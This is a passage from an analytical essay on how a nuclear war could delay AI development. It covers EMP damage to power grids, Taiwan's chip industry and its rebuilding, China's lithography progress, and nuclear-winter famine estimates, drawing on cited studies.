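EPRI's transformer estimates rest on a fairly simple idea. Metal takes time to warm up, so a short current does less harm than a long one of the same strength. For a steady current, the temperature rise after a time t is about

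rise = final rise × (1 − e^(−t/τ)),

where τ measures how slowly the part warms. If τ is five minutes and the current lasts two, the part gets only a third of the way to its final temperature.

EPRI applied a more detailed version to tens of thousands of transformers, modeling one explosion at a time over each of 11 locations. It assumed that the transformers were already hot and that the grid kept running, which prolongs the current. *The Potential for Long-Term and Large-Scale Disruptions to the Bulk–Power System* (Horton, 2017) gave the first results, and EPRI's *Updated Late-Time High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (E3 HEMP) Transformer Thermal Assessment* (2022) revised them with 84 more models of how transformers heat up.

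| EPRI analysis | Peak field (volts per km) | Transformers at risk, by location |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 24 | 3–14 |
| 2019 | 35 | 3–21 |
| 2019 field with the added models | 35 | 13–49 |
| 2022, current threat | 25 | 0–1 |
| 2022, possible future threat | 50 | 2–8 |

One transformer design accounts for almost all of the increase from 21 to 49. Earlier estimates for Oak Ridge National Laboratory ranged from little damage, in a 1993 study, to the loss of up to 100 transformers, in a 2010 study.

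### Criticisms and later work

The Electromagnetic Defense Task Force's *Technical Review of Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) Report* (2019) criticized EPRI's assumptions. The task force, whose members came from the military, government and industry, objected that EPRI had considered only one weapon and only the transmission system, leaving out power stations and local distribution. It also noted that EPRI's relays had failed at 15,000 to 80,000 volts, whereas the EMP Commission had seen trouble at 3,000 to 5,000. The gap matters because the commission calculated that long substation cables could pick up more than 20,000 volts.

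EPRI expected the basic E1 pulse to damage or disrupt relays at about 5% of line terminals, and called this a moderate concern. The task force replied that overgrown trees touching power lines had been enough to start the 2003 blackout, which cut power to 50 million people in North America. Thousands of simultaneous faults would surely be worse. This is a strong reason not to be confident that a blackout would be limited, though it is little help in estimating how many transformers would burn out.

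The task force also preferred a peak E3 field of 85 volts per km, based on Soviet test data, to EPRI's figure of 35. EPRI's later results weaken that complaint somewhat by showing that peak strength alone is a poor measure of danger. The Los Alamos field of 35 volts per km put six times as many transformers at risk as a field of 50 volts per km from other sources, because it covered a much larger area. But EPRI didn't test a field of 85 volts per km, or several explosions together.

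There is little dispute about the narrower scope of the 2019 study. In EPRI Journal's *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them*, Horton warned readers not to conclude that EPRI had solved the problem, because a pulse would hit everything, not just transmission.

The two sides also consider different kinds of transformer damage. EPRI's thermal studies cover overheating from E3. The EMP Commission feared that E1 would disable the relays, leaving transformers exposed to violent surges as the grid collapsed. A transformer could survive the heating and still fail in this way, so EPRI's low numbers do not rule out larger losses.

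The US Department of Energy set official test pulses in a memo, *Physical Characteristics of HEMP Waveform Benchmarks* (Brouillette, 2021), and EPRI's *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse Waveform Application Guide* (2023) explains how to apply them. At Sandia National Laboratories, Pierre, Krofcheck and colleagues tried to model E1 and E3 together in *Modeling Framework for Bulk Electric Grid Impacts from HEMP E1 and E3* (2021). They ran 1,000 scenarios on a small artificial grid. In each, a relay might keep working, need a restart or be permanently damaged. The model then reconnects everything that had only switched off and calculates how many customers the remaining equipment can supply. This is the right calculation for a real grid too, but the Sandia team says much work remains before it can give realistic answers.

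On present evidence, one high-altitude explosion would probably cause a very large blackout but destroy few transformers by overheating. The number of relays and controllers it would ruin is much harder to estimate, and could determine whether the blackout lasts days or months.

### How long repairs would take

A grid that has shut itself down can be restored quickly. Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power in April 2025 and had almost all of it back by the next morning. After the 2003 blackout in North America, most customers had power again within two days. In both cases, engineers could draw on neighboring grids that were still working.

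If no neighboring grid is working, engineers need a black start, in which a generator starts without outside power. Hydroelectric plants and small diesel or gas units can do this, but coal, nuclear and large gas plants need power from elsewhere to start. Engineers then add generators and customers in small steps, keeping supply and demand matched, because a large mismatch shuts the grid down again. Restoring a large grid with little damage would probably take between a few days and about a month.

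Restoring power would take months if electronics were damaged, since crews would have to visit thousands of sites to find the faults. After Hurricane Maria in 2017, Puerto Rico needed about 11 months to reconnect its last customers, with help from the mainland. If warheads or fires also destroyed many large transformers, restoration would more plausibly take several months to several years, and some areas might wait longer.

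The wait for a new large transformer was nearly three years in 2008, and American buyers still commonly waited two to four years in 2025, partly because of demand from data centers. The United States imports most of its largest transformers, and each is largely custom-built, so a spare from one site may not fit another. Yet a transformer is much easier to make than an AI chip. It requires special steel, copper, insulation and skilled workers, and many industrial countries could still bring these together after a war.

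Engineers could also manage with less by moving transformers from closed factories, running lines below capacity and supplying a few districts at a time. Demand would be far lower than before the war, particularly if cities had burned.

### Communications and satellites

The EMP Commission considered grid restoration impossible without some form of communication, and telephone networks themselves need power. Optical fibers do not pick up the pulse, but the amplifiers along them and the landing stations that power undersea cables need electricity.

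Satellites could fill some of the gaps if they survived. More than ten thousand are working today, most in low orbits, where an artificial radiation belt like the one Starfish Prime created could shorten their lives. Many would probably fail over weeks or months instead of at once, so rescue and repair crews might have satellite internet at first and then lose it. Navigation satellites fly much higher and are better protected against radiation.

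Because the radiation belt would extend beyond the countries at war, a neutral country far from the explosion could lose satellite links even if its whole grid survived. This would be more a nuisance than a disaster for AI work, because data centers send most of their traffic through fiber, and a model can run with no outside connection.

### Electricity for surviving AI chips

There is no good public evidence on how modern AI servers would respond to E1. Metal cabinets and optical cables would give some protection, but power cables and electronic cooling controls would let the surge in. Unconnected chips in storage should be the safest. Even if all of a data center's chips survived, it could lose the controllers for its cooling pumps, and its most powerful liquid-cooled machines would not run until someone replaced those controllers.

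When the grid fails, batteries usually carry a data center for a few minutes while diesel generators start. Their fuel tanks commonly hold enough for one to three days at full load, but E1 might damage the generators' electronic controls. Some AI sites have less backup because a training run can stop and resume from its last saved copy.

The same fuel goes much further if the owner runs only a few chips. A 100-megawatt site with two days of diesel could in principle supply the 80 kilowatts that forty AI chips need for

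100,000 kilowatts × 2 days ÷ 80 kilowatts = 2,500 days,

or almost seven years. In practice, untreated diesel starts to spoil after about a year, and the government would probably take most of it for hospitals and water pumps. Even so, fuel would rarely prevent people from running existing models. Training is different. At full load, a 100-megawatt site burns roughly 650,000 liters of diesel a day, or about twenty tanker trucks.

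A site that runs out of power loses whatever was in its working memory, including any unsaved training progress. The chips can sit unpowered for a long time, but water in cooling pipes may freeze in winter, and damp air can corrode contacts. Worn solid-state drives can lose data after months without power, especially in the heat, while hard disks and tapes keep it for years. Someone would need to drain the pipes and copy the model weights, ideally within weeks.

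Many of the newest AI campuses have their own gas turbines, so they could run without the public grid, but they would still need gas from pipelines. Gas plants burn fuel as it arrives and store little, whereas coal plants hold enough for a week to a month. Some pipeline compressors and gas wells run on electricity, so a blackout can cut off fuel to the gas plants that would help restore power.

Nuclear plants have fuel for many months, and technology companies have signed contracts for their output. But reactors normally shut down when the grid fails, and American rules forbid a plant from restarting until it has independent outside power. The EMP Commission noted that this requirement is legal, not physical, so a government could waive it in an emergency. While shut down without outside power, the plant would burn diesel to cool its fuel.

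Sites near hydroelectric dams would be better placed than either. A dam can start without power from the grid and stores its own energy, and local demand might be low enough after a war to leave tens of megawatts spare. The first new training runs would likely happen there.

If the bursts shut down the grid without destroying many large transformers, large training runs in the United States might be delayed by a few months, mostly because other users would get power first. If many transformers were destroyed, the delay could be several years, and AI companies would compete with water utilities and food plants for replacements. A gigawatt data center campus has several large transformers of its own, and a government short of them might well take those.

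## A nuclear war over Taiwan and the rebuilding of chipmaking

Nearly all leading AI chips come from one company's factories in Taiwan, whereas many countries know how to make the older equipment that a country could use to restore its power grid. If the United States and China fought a nuclear war that destroyed Taiwan's chip factories or cut them off from the rest of the world, anyone who wanted many more AI chips would have to wait for new factories. How long they waited would depend largely on how much of the chip industry survived outside Taiwan.

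### Where the chip industry is

Taiwan makes 62% of the world's most advanced logic chips, which do calculations, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The Taiwanese company TSMC earns 70% of the revenue of all foundries, the companies that make chips to other companies' designs. Two other Taiwanese companies, UMC and PSMC, make older types of chips for cars, appliances and industrial machines. Taiwanese companies also assemble most of the world's AI servers, partly in other countries.

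South Korea is almost as important to AI as Taiwan. SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, and the third producer, the American company Micron, makes much of its memory in Taiwan and Japan. If the war spread to South Korea, production of AI chips would mostly stop even if every TSMC fab survived.

ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers, and each of its EUV machines has more than 100,000 components, according to the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. The optics come from a subsidiary of the German company Zeiss that makes EUV parts only for ASML. Another German company, Trumpf, makes the lasers, and ASML's light source business, Cymer, is in California.

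Japanese companies supply about half of the world's silicon wafers and most of the photoresist, the light-sensitive chemical that coats them. American companies dominate the software for designing chips and sell many of the machines that deposit, etch and inspect each layer.

China makes roughly half of the world's printed circuit boards, which hold finished chips and connect them. According to *Chained to China* (2025) by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, losing these boards would probably shut down American electronics manufacturing in several industries. A war with China would cut off that supply immediately, whatever happened in Taiwan. But boards are much easier to make than chips, so other countries could probably expand production within a year or two.

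China would also suffer from the loss of Taiwan. Epoch AI traced chips through each country's economy and estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed to a shock in chip supply as the United States. But *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that a war would disrupt China's own chip production less than Taiwan's unless someone bombed the Chinese fabs, which might happen in a nuclear war.

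### Why one missing input stops production

A chipmaker cannot make up for a missing input by using more of another. The number of finished processors is at most

output = the smallest value of (supply of an input ÷ amount each processor needs).

Nvidia's Blackwell processor combines two large pieces of silicon, called dies, with eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory. A country with enough dies for a million processors and enough memory for 50,000 can make only 50,000.

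TSMC already makes advanced chips in Arizona, including 100 million a year for Apple, according to AppleInsider's *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year* (2026). If these average one square centimeter, a little smaller than a typical phone processor, they contain as much silicon as six million Blackwell processors. Defects and wasted space at the edges of wafers might reduce the number of Blackwells to three or four million. In a study of the Chinese company Huawei, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will make 5.9 million AI processors in 2026, so Arizona could in principle provide the silicon for more than half of them. But most of the memory would still have to come from South Korea, and when Nvidia began making AI chips in Arizona in 2025, the wafers had to go to Taiwan for packaging.

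In peacetime, companies often find a substitute for a lost material quickly. *Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay by the independent writer Gwern, describes an explosion in 1993 at a Sumitomo Chemical factory in Japan that removed at least 60% of the world's supply of a resin for packaging chips. One American dealer saw the price of memory more than double in four weeks, but the industry identified plenty of alternatives to the resin within a week.

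TSMC has coped with the recent fighting in the Middle East in a similar way. Its chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, said the effect was manageable because TSMC buys from several suppliers and keeps safety stocks (ChinaTechNews, *TSMC is accelerating Arizona fab buildout to capitalize on AI demand*, 2026). After a nuclear war, the stocks would run out and some of the alternative suppliers might no longer exist.

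### What a fab loses when it stops

Even a very short power interruption can sharply reduce a fab's output. In December 2010 the voltage at a Toshiba memory fab dropped for about 0.07 seconds. Gwern reports that the fab took two days to return to full operation and lost 20% of its output for the quarter. In 2019 a 13-minute power cut at another fab, which Toshiba shared with Western Digital, reduced the world's flash memory output that quarter by an estimated 16%. The losses are large partly because a fab is always full of half-finished wafers. Epoch AI assumes five months between the start of a memory wafer and the finished AI chip, so an outage can ruin months of work.

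A nuclear war could cut a fab's power for much longer. Without power, the fans stop pushing air through the filters, dust and damp reach the machines, and precise alignments drift. Engineers would have to clean, test and recalibrate hundreds of machines before the fab could make chips again. A government that hoped to use the fab later would benefit from supplying it with a little power in the meantime. Gwern estimates that a fab uses about 60 megawatts. The newest ones use more, but keeping the air clean and dry would take only a fraction of that.

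Fabs also use gases and chemicals continuously. They can extract nitrogen from the air, but helium comes from a few natural gas fields, and photoresist has a limited shelf life.

The most advanced machines also need constant service. According to Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025), an EUV machine fires a laser at drops of molten tin 50,000 times a second to make a plasma at 200,000 degrees Celsius, and its mirrors take months to produce. The tin gradually dirties the nearest mirror, so ASML keeps technicians and spare parts close to its customers' fabs. Taiwanese fabs that survived intact but isolated would probably stop making their best chips within months, whoever controlled the island.

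### Gwern's argument about fabs

Gwern argues that governments could slow the progress of computing by controlling fabs, because they are few, costly and fragile. Fewer than 14 companies make most of the world's chips. The cost of a leading fab rose from about $1.5 billion in 1998 to an expected $20 billion in 2017, so a company might not survive losing one or two. Gwern thinks states could exploit these weaknesses but terrorist groups could not, since fabs are easy to guard against a small attack.

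The strongest evidence of lasting damage comes from the hard drive industry. In 2011 floods struck the center of hard drive production in Thailand, which had a quarter of the world's manufacturing capacity. Shipments recovered in about a year, but prices took about two years to return to their earlier level, and then fell more slowly than they had before the floods. Mergers probably contributed too, because they had left only three hard drive manufacturers, which had less reason to compete.

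Gwern expects attacks on fabs in one country and its neighbors to delay progress by years, not decades, because companies would rebuild elsewhere and expand their remaining fabs. That estimate seems about right for the loss of Taiwan alone, but it is much less reassuring for a war that also damaged South Korea, Japan and the United States. Gwern points out that the long run of progress in chips has all happened without a nuclear exchange.

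### How long new fabs take

TSMC's project in Arizona is a good guide to how fast a company can build fabs with full outside help. TSMC announced it in 2020. By July 2026, after five years of construction, the first fab was increasing its production of 4-nanometer chips and contributing to profits, as Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*. (Names like "4-nanometer" refer to generations of manufacturing. A smaller number means that more transistors, the tiny switches that do the calculations, fit in the same area.)

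TSMC's second Arizona fab was due to receive its equipment in late 2026. TSMC aims to start volume production there in the second half of 2027, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). Equipment for the third fab is due in September 2027. In December 2026 TSMC began building a fifth without announcing when it would produce chips.

These fabs could draw on TSMC's experience making the same kinds of chips in Taiwan, its own engineers, and all its usual suppliers. TSMC still postponed the first fab's opening because it didn't have enough skilled workers to install the equipment. Less advanced fabs can be built faster. TSMC's first fab in Japan, which makes older types of chips, took less than three years from the start of construction in 2022 to volume production in late 2024.

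TSMC now plans to spend $265 billion in Arizona. In 2021 Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association estimated that replacing Taiwan's foundries after a permanent loss would take at least three years and $350 billion. They estimated that making every major region self-sufficient in chips would raise chip prices by 35% to 65% and cost $1 trillion or more. The AI industry spends about that much on capital projects in a year, so a healthy world economy could afford it. But money would not help much if the companies that make chipmaking machines and chemicals had been destroyed.

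If the war spared the rest of the industry, Samsung and Intel could make some of the missing AI chips, but Nvidia and other designers would first need a year or longer to adapt their products. Production might recover partly in two or three years and fully in five to eight. Losing South Korea's memory factories as well would probably add several years. If the war also destroyed ASML or Zeiss, chipmakers could use their existing EUV machines until the spare parts ran out, but would then have to recreate a technology that took ASML nearly two decades to develop.

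### Would chip output fall to early-2000s levels?

One forum author has claimed that losing Taiwan's chip industry would reduce world production to early-2000s levels for perhaps 15 years. The amount of silicon that fabs consume gives a rough test of the first part. By the count of the trade association SEMI, they used just over 12 billion square inches of wafers in 2024, compared with about 5 billion a year in the early 2000s. Taiwan has roughly a fifth of the world's wafer capacity, so losing it would leave

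12 billion × 0.8 = 9.6 billion square inches,

which is about the level of 2013 or 2014. If the war also stopped the fabs in mainland China, which have at least another fifth of capacity, output would fall to about 7 billion, near the level of 2005 or 2006. South Korean and American fabs could still make far more advanced chips than anyone could at that time.

The claim therefore looks too pessimistic for the loss of Taiwan alone, unless a lack of Taiwanese parts and materials stopped fabs in other countries. It is closer to the truth for AI chips, because so many of them come from Taiwan. The supply of new AI compute could fall by more than 80% for a year or two.

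Fifteen years also seems too long if the makers of machines and chemicals survive, since the first Arizona fab took about five. The best argument for a longer delay is that much of what TSMC knows about making chips with few defects exists only in its engineers' experience, and a new fab without them could take years to reach good results. If the war badly damaged Europe and Japan too, 15 years might be optimistic.

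### China's attempt to make AI chips without outside help

China has spent several years trying to build an advanced chip industry while other countries have restricted what it can buy. It has never been able to import an EUV machine. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020. The United States imposed much broader export controls in 2022 and extended them to high-bandwidth memory in December 2024.

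SMIC, China's leading foundry, was making 7-nanometer chips for Huawei's phones by 2023, five years after TSMC began producing chips of that generation. But CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* explains that SMIC relied on ASML machines that China had stockpiled before the restrictions. These machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, which has a longer wavelength than EUV light and cannot print such fine lines in one exposure. SMIC prints finer lines by exposing the same layer several times with different masks, which takes longer and leaves more room for error. According to the AI Futures Project, China imported about 180 DUV machines from 2021 to 2024.

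SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, compared with about 224 million for the TSMC process for Nvidia's next generation of chips. Epoch AI expects SMIC to stay at roughly its present level until at least the end of the decade.

Huawei designs the AI chips that SMIC makes. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. They amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Memory limits Huawei's output more than anything else, and Epoch AI's breakdown suggests that production still depends on foreign suppliers.

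| Memory in Huawei's 2026 AI chips | Estimated number of chips |
|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| High-bandwidth memory, foreign, stockpiled or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| High-bandwidth memory, Chinese | 240,000 |
| High-bandwidth memory, foreign, smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

About a third of the chips need foreign memory. Huawei also obtained around $500 million worth of processor wafers from TSMC in 2024 through another company. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory before the controls began, but Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up what remains in 2026. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

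That is a tiny share, but it would still be useful to a country recovering from a war. The 240,000 chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory are equivalent to about 120,000 H100s. In theory, they could complete a training run as large as Grok 4's in about four months, but it would take longer in practice because Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's. When the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips, it could not complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia. China's experience suggests that a large, rich country with restricted imports can make enough chips to train new models but will struggle to catch up with the frontier.

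### China's lithography machines

China has done better with other chipmaking equipment than with lithography, the printing of patterns on wafers. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, found that Chinese companies gained eight percentage points of market share in dry etching tools between 2019 and 2024. YMTC, a memory maker that used to buy about half of its equipment from the United States, is moving toward fabs with mostly Chinese tools, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). TrendForce also reports plans to build about five Chinese DUV lithography machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) compares the current rate of five a year with ASML's 130.

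The most advanced Chinese DUV machine, made by Yuliangsheng, is comparable to a model that ASML designed in 2008, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's top chip execs admit fragmentation is undermining the country's ASML alternative*. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* that the machine uses projection lenses from Zeiss, although Zeiss says that it sells lithography optics only to ASML. China may therefore be unable to make the machine's main optical part well enough yet.

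A secret laboratory in Shenzhen completed a prototype EUV machine in early 2025. It fills almost an entire factory floor and produces EUV light, but it had made no working chips when Reuters described it that December. People with knowledge of the project told Reuters that former ASML engineers had made it possible. Staff salvaged parts from old ASML machines and bought others secondhand, while about 100 recent graduates took components apart to learn how to copy them. In October 2026 a Chinese startup showed an EUV light source with 90% domestic components. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* gives its power as 15 watts. ASML needed about 250 watts for commercial production.

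Forecasts for Chinese lithography vary widely, partly because they refer to different achievements.

| Forecast | DUV | EUV |
|---|---|---|
| The bank UBS, reported by TrendForce | Large-scale production of machines in 2–5 years | Unlikely within ten years |
| AI Futures Project | Large-scale production of 7-nanometer chips in 2032–2038 | Large-scale production of 5-nanometer chips in 2037–2044 |
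| People close to the Shenzhen project, reported by Reuters | – | First working chips from the prototype around 2030 |

Even if the first working chips appeared in 2030, large-scale production could still be many years away. ASML had a prototype EUV machine in 2001, but the first commercial chips made with its EUV machines came only in 2019.

The AI Futures Project bases its estimates on ASML's history. It judges China's 2025 prototype to be similar to the demonstration machines ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008. TSMC began making 5-nanometer chips with EUV in 2020, 12 to 14 years later, and adding that interval to 2025 gives 2037 to 2039. The later end of the range in the table comes from adding 23 years to 2021, when a serious Chinese effort began. That is the time between the start of commercial EUV development in 1997 and TSMC's production in 2020.

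This method is rough because it relies on only one company's experience. China might be faster because it knows which approaches worked, can copy or steal designs, and can use AI to write software and simulate experiments. It might be slower because its suppliers have much less experience than Zeiss or Trumpf. Even for some of the older DUV machines, Chinese companies supply less than 1% of the photoresist.

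### How a country after a war would compare with China

A country cut off by war would have a much harder task than China has had. China is at peace and has a huge economy, thousands of engineers on the EUV project alone, and a state fund with $48 billion for its latest phase. TrendForce expects chipmakers in China to spend about $44 billion on fab equipment in 2026. China is also only partly cut off. It can still import some DUV machines, recruit engineers abroad and buy old parts at auction, and it still depends on foreign optics and memory.

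After a large war, such a country might have no trade in chip equipment. Its government would need many of the country's chemists, machinists and electrical engineers for the power grid, water supply and farm machinery. One medium-sized country would find it almost impossible to reproduce ASML's network of 5,100 suppliers under those conditions. A group of surviving countries that kept trading with each other would have a far better chance.

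A post-war country would have some advantages, though. Chinese chipmakers have been reluctant to use domestic lithography machines because ASML's are better, so Chinese toolmakers have lacked the practice they need. With nothing else to buy, a post-war fab would have to use local machines and help improve them. The surviving owners of restricted technology might also agree to share it, because American export controls would matter less if the United States could not enforce them, and ASML, if it survived intact, would need new customers.

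The most important advantage would be a lower standard for success. Huawei has to compete with Nvidia, but a post-war government might be satisfied with any chip that could train a useful model.

### Making older chips

Many well-known AI models, including GPT-3 and reportedly GPT-4, were trained on Nvidia's V100 and A100 chips, which TSMC made with DUV light and no EUV machines. The comparison below uses Nvidia's specifications for the 16-bit arithmetic common in training.

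| Chip | Year | Generation | Chips needed to match one H100 | Power needed to match one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 12 nanometers, DUV | 8 | 2.4 kilowatts |
| A100 | 2020 | 7 nanometers, DUV | 3.2 | 1.3 kilowatts |
| H100 | 2022 | 4 nanometers, EUV | 1 | 0.7 kilowatts |

A country with surviving DUV machines could therefore make useful AI chips, but it would need more silicon and electricity for the same computing power. It would also need more network connections between the chips, which would slow down training and cause more failures. Huawei already connects 384 of its weaker chips into one system to compete with Nvidia's systems of 72.

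Inexperienced workers would make many defective chips, especially large ones. If defects fall at random, the share of good dies is about

share = e^(−area × defects per unit of area).

Epoch AI gives the example of a fab where 70% of 137-square-millimeter phone chips work. With the same density of defects, only 12% of 800-square-millimeter dies would work, compared with about 35% of 400-square-millimeter dies. Epoch AI thinks this is probably why Huawei chose smaller dies for its latest chip and joined two of them together.

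High-bandwidth memory might be harder to replace than the processor. Huawei's answer has been to put slower memory in half of its 2026 chips. When a model writes a response, the chip must read the weights it uses again for each token, or fragment of a word. For a single user, the maximum speed is therefore

tokens per second = memory speed ÷ size of the weights read for each token.

If a model has to fetch 40 gigabytes from memory for each token it generates, Huawei's chip with slower memory, at 1,600 gigabytes a second, could generate at most 40 tokens a second. The version with faster memory could generate at most 100. Both speeds are fine for running an existing model. Slow memory limits speed less when a model processes a long document, because the chip does more calculation for each piece of data it fetches.

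It would not take many wafers to make a useful number of older chips. GPT-4's cluster was equivalent to about 8,000 H100s, or 64,000 V100s. A standard wafer has room for around 65 dies as large as the V100's. If only 12% worked, each wafer would provide about eight, and a fab would need

64,000 ÷ 8 = 8,000 wafers.

A medium-sized fab can process that many wafers in a month, though each one takes two or three months to finish. The whole cluster would draw about 38 megawatts, assuming the data center used twice as much power as its chips. The hard part would be getting a fab to work at all and securing suitable memory, packaging and chemicals.

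A country that managed this could train new models as large as GPT-4. Returning to the frontier would be far harder, because the same cluster would need nearly five years to repeat Grok 4's training run.

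## Nuclear winter and who would have food

Smoke from burning cities could dim the sun for years, even on other continents. A country that was never hit and still had a working power grid could therefore lose several harvests in a row, and people who were short of food would have little reason to build data centers.

The idea dates from 1982, when Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out that a nuclear war would set forests on fire and fill the lower atmosphere with dark smoke. A year later another group realized that burning cities would produce even more smoke and send it higher, and named the result nuclear winter. *How fear of nuclear winter has helped save the world, so far* (Robock, Xia and colleagues, 2023) tells this history. Robock and Xia's group, centered on Rutgers University in New Jersey, has produced most of the modern estimates and openly campaigns for the abolition of nuclear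 weapons.

### From burning cities to failed harvests

Soot has to reach the stratosphere, the stable air above the weather, to cool the planet for long. The amount that does so is

soot aloft = area burned × fuel burned per unit of area × share of fuel that becomes soot × share of soot that rises above the rain.

Errors in these four factors multiply. If each could be double or half its best estimate, the result could be too high or too low by a factor of 16.

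The National Academies committee lists large gaps in knowledge about all four. Modern cities have different building materials and fire standards from the cities that burned in 1945. A nuclear blast also knocks buildings down, and researchers don't know well how rubble burns compared with standing buildings. Separate fires can merge into a firestorm where fuel is dense and the weather favorable, driving a strong column of hot smoke upward. If fuel is sparse, the fire moves across the ground with the wind, much as a wildfire does. The smoke contains lighter organic particles as well as black soot, and the mixture affects how much sunlight it absorbs.

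Below about 12 km, rain and snow usually remove smoke within days or weeks. Smoke that gets higher can stay for years, because the stratosphere has no rain and its air mixes very little up and down. Sunlight also heats the dark particles, which lifts them further. For a war that puts 5 Tg of soot aloft, the Rutgers group calculated that the share remaining after t years would be about

share = e^(−t/7),

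or 65% after three years and 24% after ten. How much soot the rain would remove on the way up is one of the biggest unknowns in the whole chain.

Climate models are more reliable for the next step, the cooling that soot would cause. Land would start to cool within weeks, and the oceans more slowly. 5 Tg of soot would cool the world by more than 1°C on average. With 150 Tg, summer temperatures would stay below freezing across much of the Northern Hemisphere, and the effects would last for more than a decade. Two climate models with very different levels of detail gave similar results for 150 Tg. Sea ice would spread into areas that don't normally freeze, including the Yellow Sea between China and Korea, and block some important ports.

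Crops can fail well before summers freeze, because a small drop in temperature shortens the growing season. In the 5 Tg case, world production of the main crops would fall by about 12% in a single year, four times the largest drop on record. Fishing could not fill the gap. The National Academies cite one fisheries model in which the world's catch falls by 30% after a 150 Tg war. One weakness of the crop estimates, according to *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* (Jehn, 2026), is that nobody has calibrated crop models for light as dim as a nuclear winter's.

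Who goes hungry after a poor harvest depends on trade. For the 5 Tg case, Robock and colleagues report that food reserves and trade could cover most of the loss in the first year. By the fifth year, 71 countries with 1.3 billion people would have over 20% less maize and wheat. This assumes governments keep selling food abroad, but they might not. During the rice crisis of 2007–2008, several exporters restricted sales to protect their own people, although the shortage was tiny by comparison.

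### Famine estimates by scenario

The best-known estimates of famine come from a study led by Lili Xia of Rutgers and published in *Nature Food* in August 2022. Scientific American's *Nuclear War Could Spark Global Famine* quotes Xia's summary: "A large percent of the people will be starving." Xia's team used crop and fishery models to estimate how many calories each country could produce after six hypothetical wars. The first five are between India and Pakistan. In the sixth, warheads hit cities in the United States, Russia, China, Japan, Britain, France and Germany.

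| Soot (Tg) | Weapons on cities | Yield of each (kilotons) | Direct deaths | People without food after two years | Share of population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 15 | 27 million | 255 million | 4% |
| 16 | 250 | 15 | 52 million | 926 million | 14% |
| 27 | 250 | 50 | 97 million | 1.4 billion | 21% |
| 37 | 250 | 100 | 127 million | 2.1 billion | 31% |
| 47 | 500 | 100 | 164 million | 2.5 billion | 37% |
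| 150 | 4,400 | 100 | 360 million | 5.3 billion | 80% |

The shares are of the 6.7 billion people who lived in the studied countries in 2010. In every row, famine threatens many more people than the explosions kill.

These numbers depend heavily on a few assumptions. Xia's team assumed that all international food trade would stop and that people would eat all stored food within months. People would get half of the crops that normally feed livestock, and animals would get the rest. Each country would give 1,911 calories a day to as many people as possible and nothing to everyone else.

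Some of these assumptions make the estimates too high, because some trade would probably survive, farmers would change crops, and a starving country would surely stop giving half of its feed grain to animals. Others make them too low, because no government could divide food so exactly. The estimates also leave out shortages of fertilizer, fuel, seeds and machine parts, and the extra ultraviolet light that would reach the ground through a damaged ozone layer. Jehn cites an estimate that losing farm inputs such as fertilizer and pesticides could cut production by up to 70%, though part of that would overlap with the losses from cold. It is hard to say whether the estimates are too high or too low overall.

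The differences between countries are probably more reliable than the totals. Argentina, Australia and New Zealand could feed their present populations even with 150 Tg of soot, because they normally export a lot of food and the southern oceans would moderate the cold. With that much soot, the United States, Russia and China would each lose more than 90% of their people to starvation. The United States and China have most of the world's AI compute and many of its AI researchers.

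The 150 Tg case is extreme, however. It has 4,400 weapons exploding on cities, while Robock and colleagues count about 4,000 deployed weapons in the whole world. In the 2,000-warhead war between the United States and Russia, only 400 do. The table allows a rough estimate of the soot from those 400. Soot per weapon ranges from 0.034 Tg in the last row, where many warheads fall on smaller or already burning cities, to 0.15 Tg in the 37 Tg row. Four hundred warheads would therefore produce

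400 × 0.034 ≈ 14 Tg to 400 × 0.15 ≈ 60 Tg.

Under the Rutgers assumptions, which are disputed, even a war aimed mainly at military targets could leave one to three billion people without food.

### The dispute over how high the soot would rise

Scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, found much milder effects in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2018). They studied a war in which India and Pakistan each explode fifty 15-kiloton weapons. Earlier studies had used simpler methods to estimate that this war would produce 5 Tg of soot. The Los Alamos team simulated the fireballs and the fires that followed. Their fires produced nearly as much soot, about 3.7 Tg, but almost all of it stayed below 12 km. None of their simulations produced a nuclear winter. The cooling was slight, lasted five years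 at most, and mainly affected the far north.

The Los Alamos team also ran its climate model with 5 Tg of soot placed directly at 9 to 13 km and got about the same cooling as the Rutgers group. The two sides therefore agree fairly well on what soot does once it is high up, but disagree about how much gets there.

Robock and colleagues argue that firestorms carried smoke into the stratosphere after the San Francisco earthquake of 1906 and the bombing of Hiroshima, and that recent forest fires have done so too. The Los Alamos team also cites large forest fires, but in support of its own view. Some smoke clearly reaches the stratosphere, so the two teams disagree about how much, and no forest fire closely resembles a modern city after a nuclear attack.

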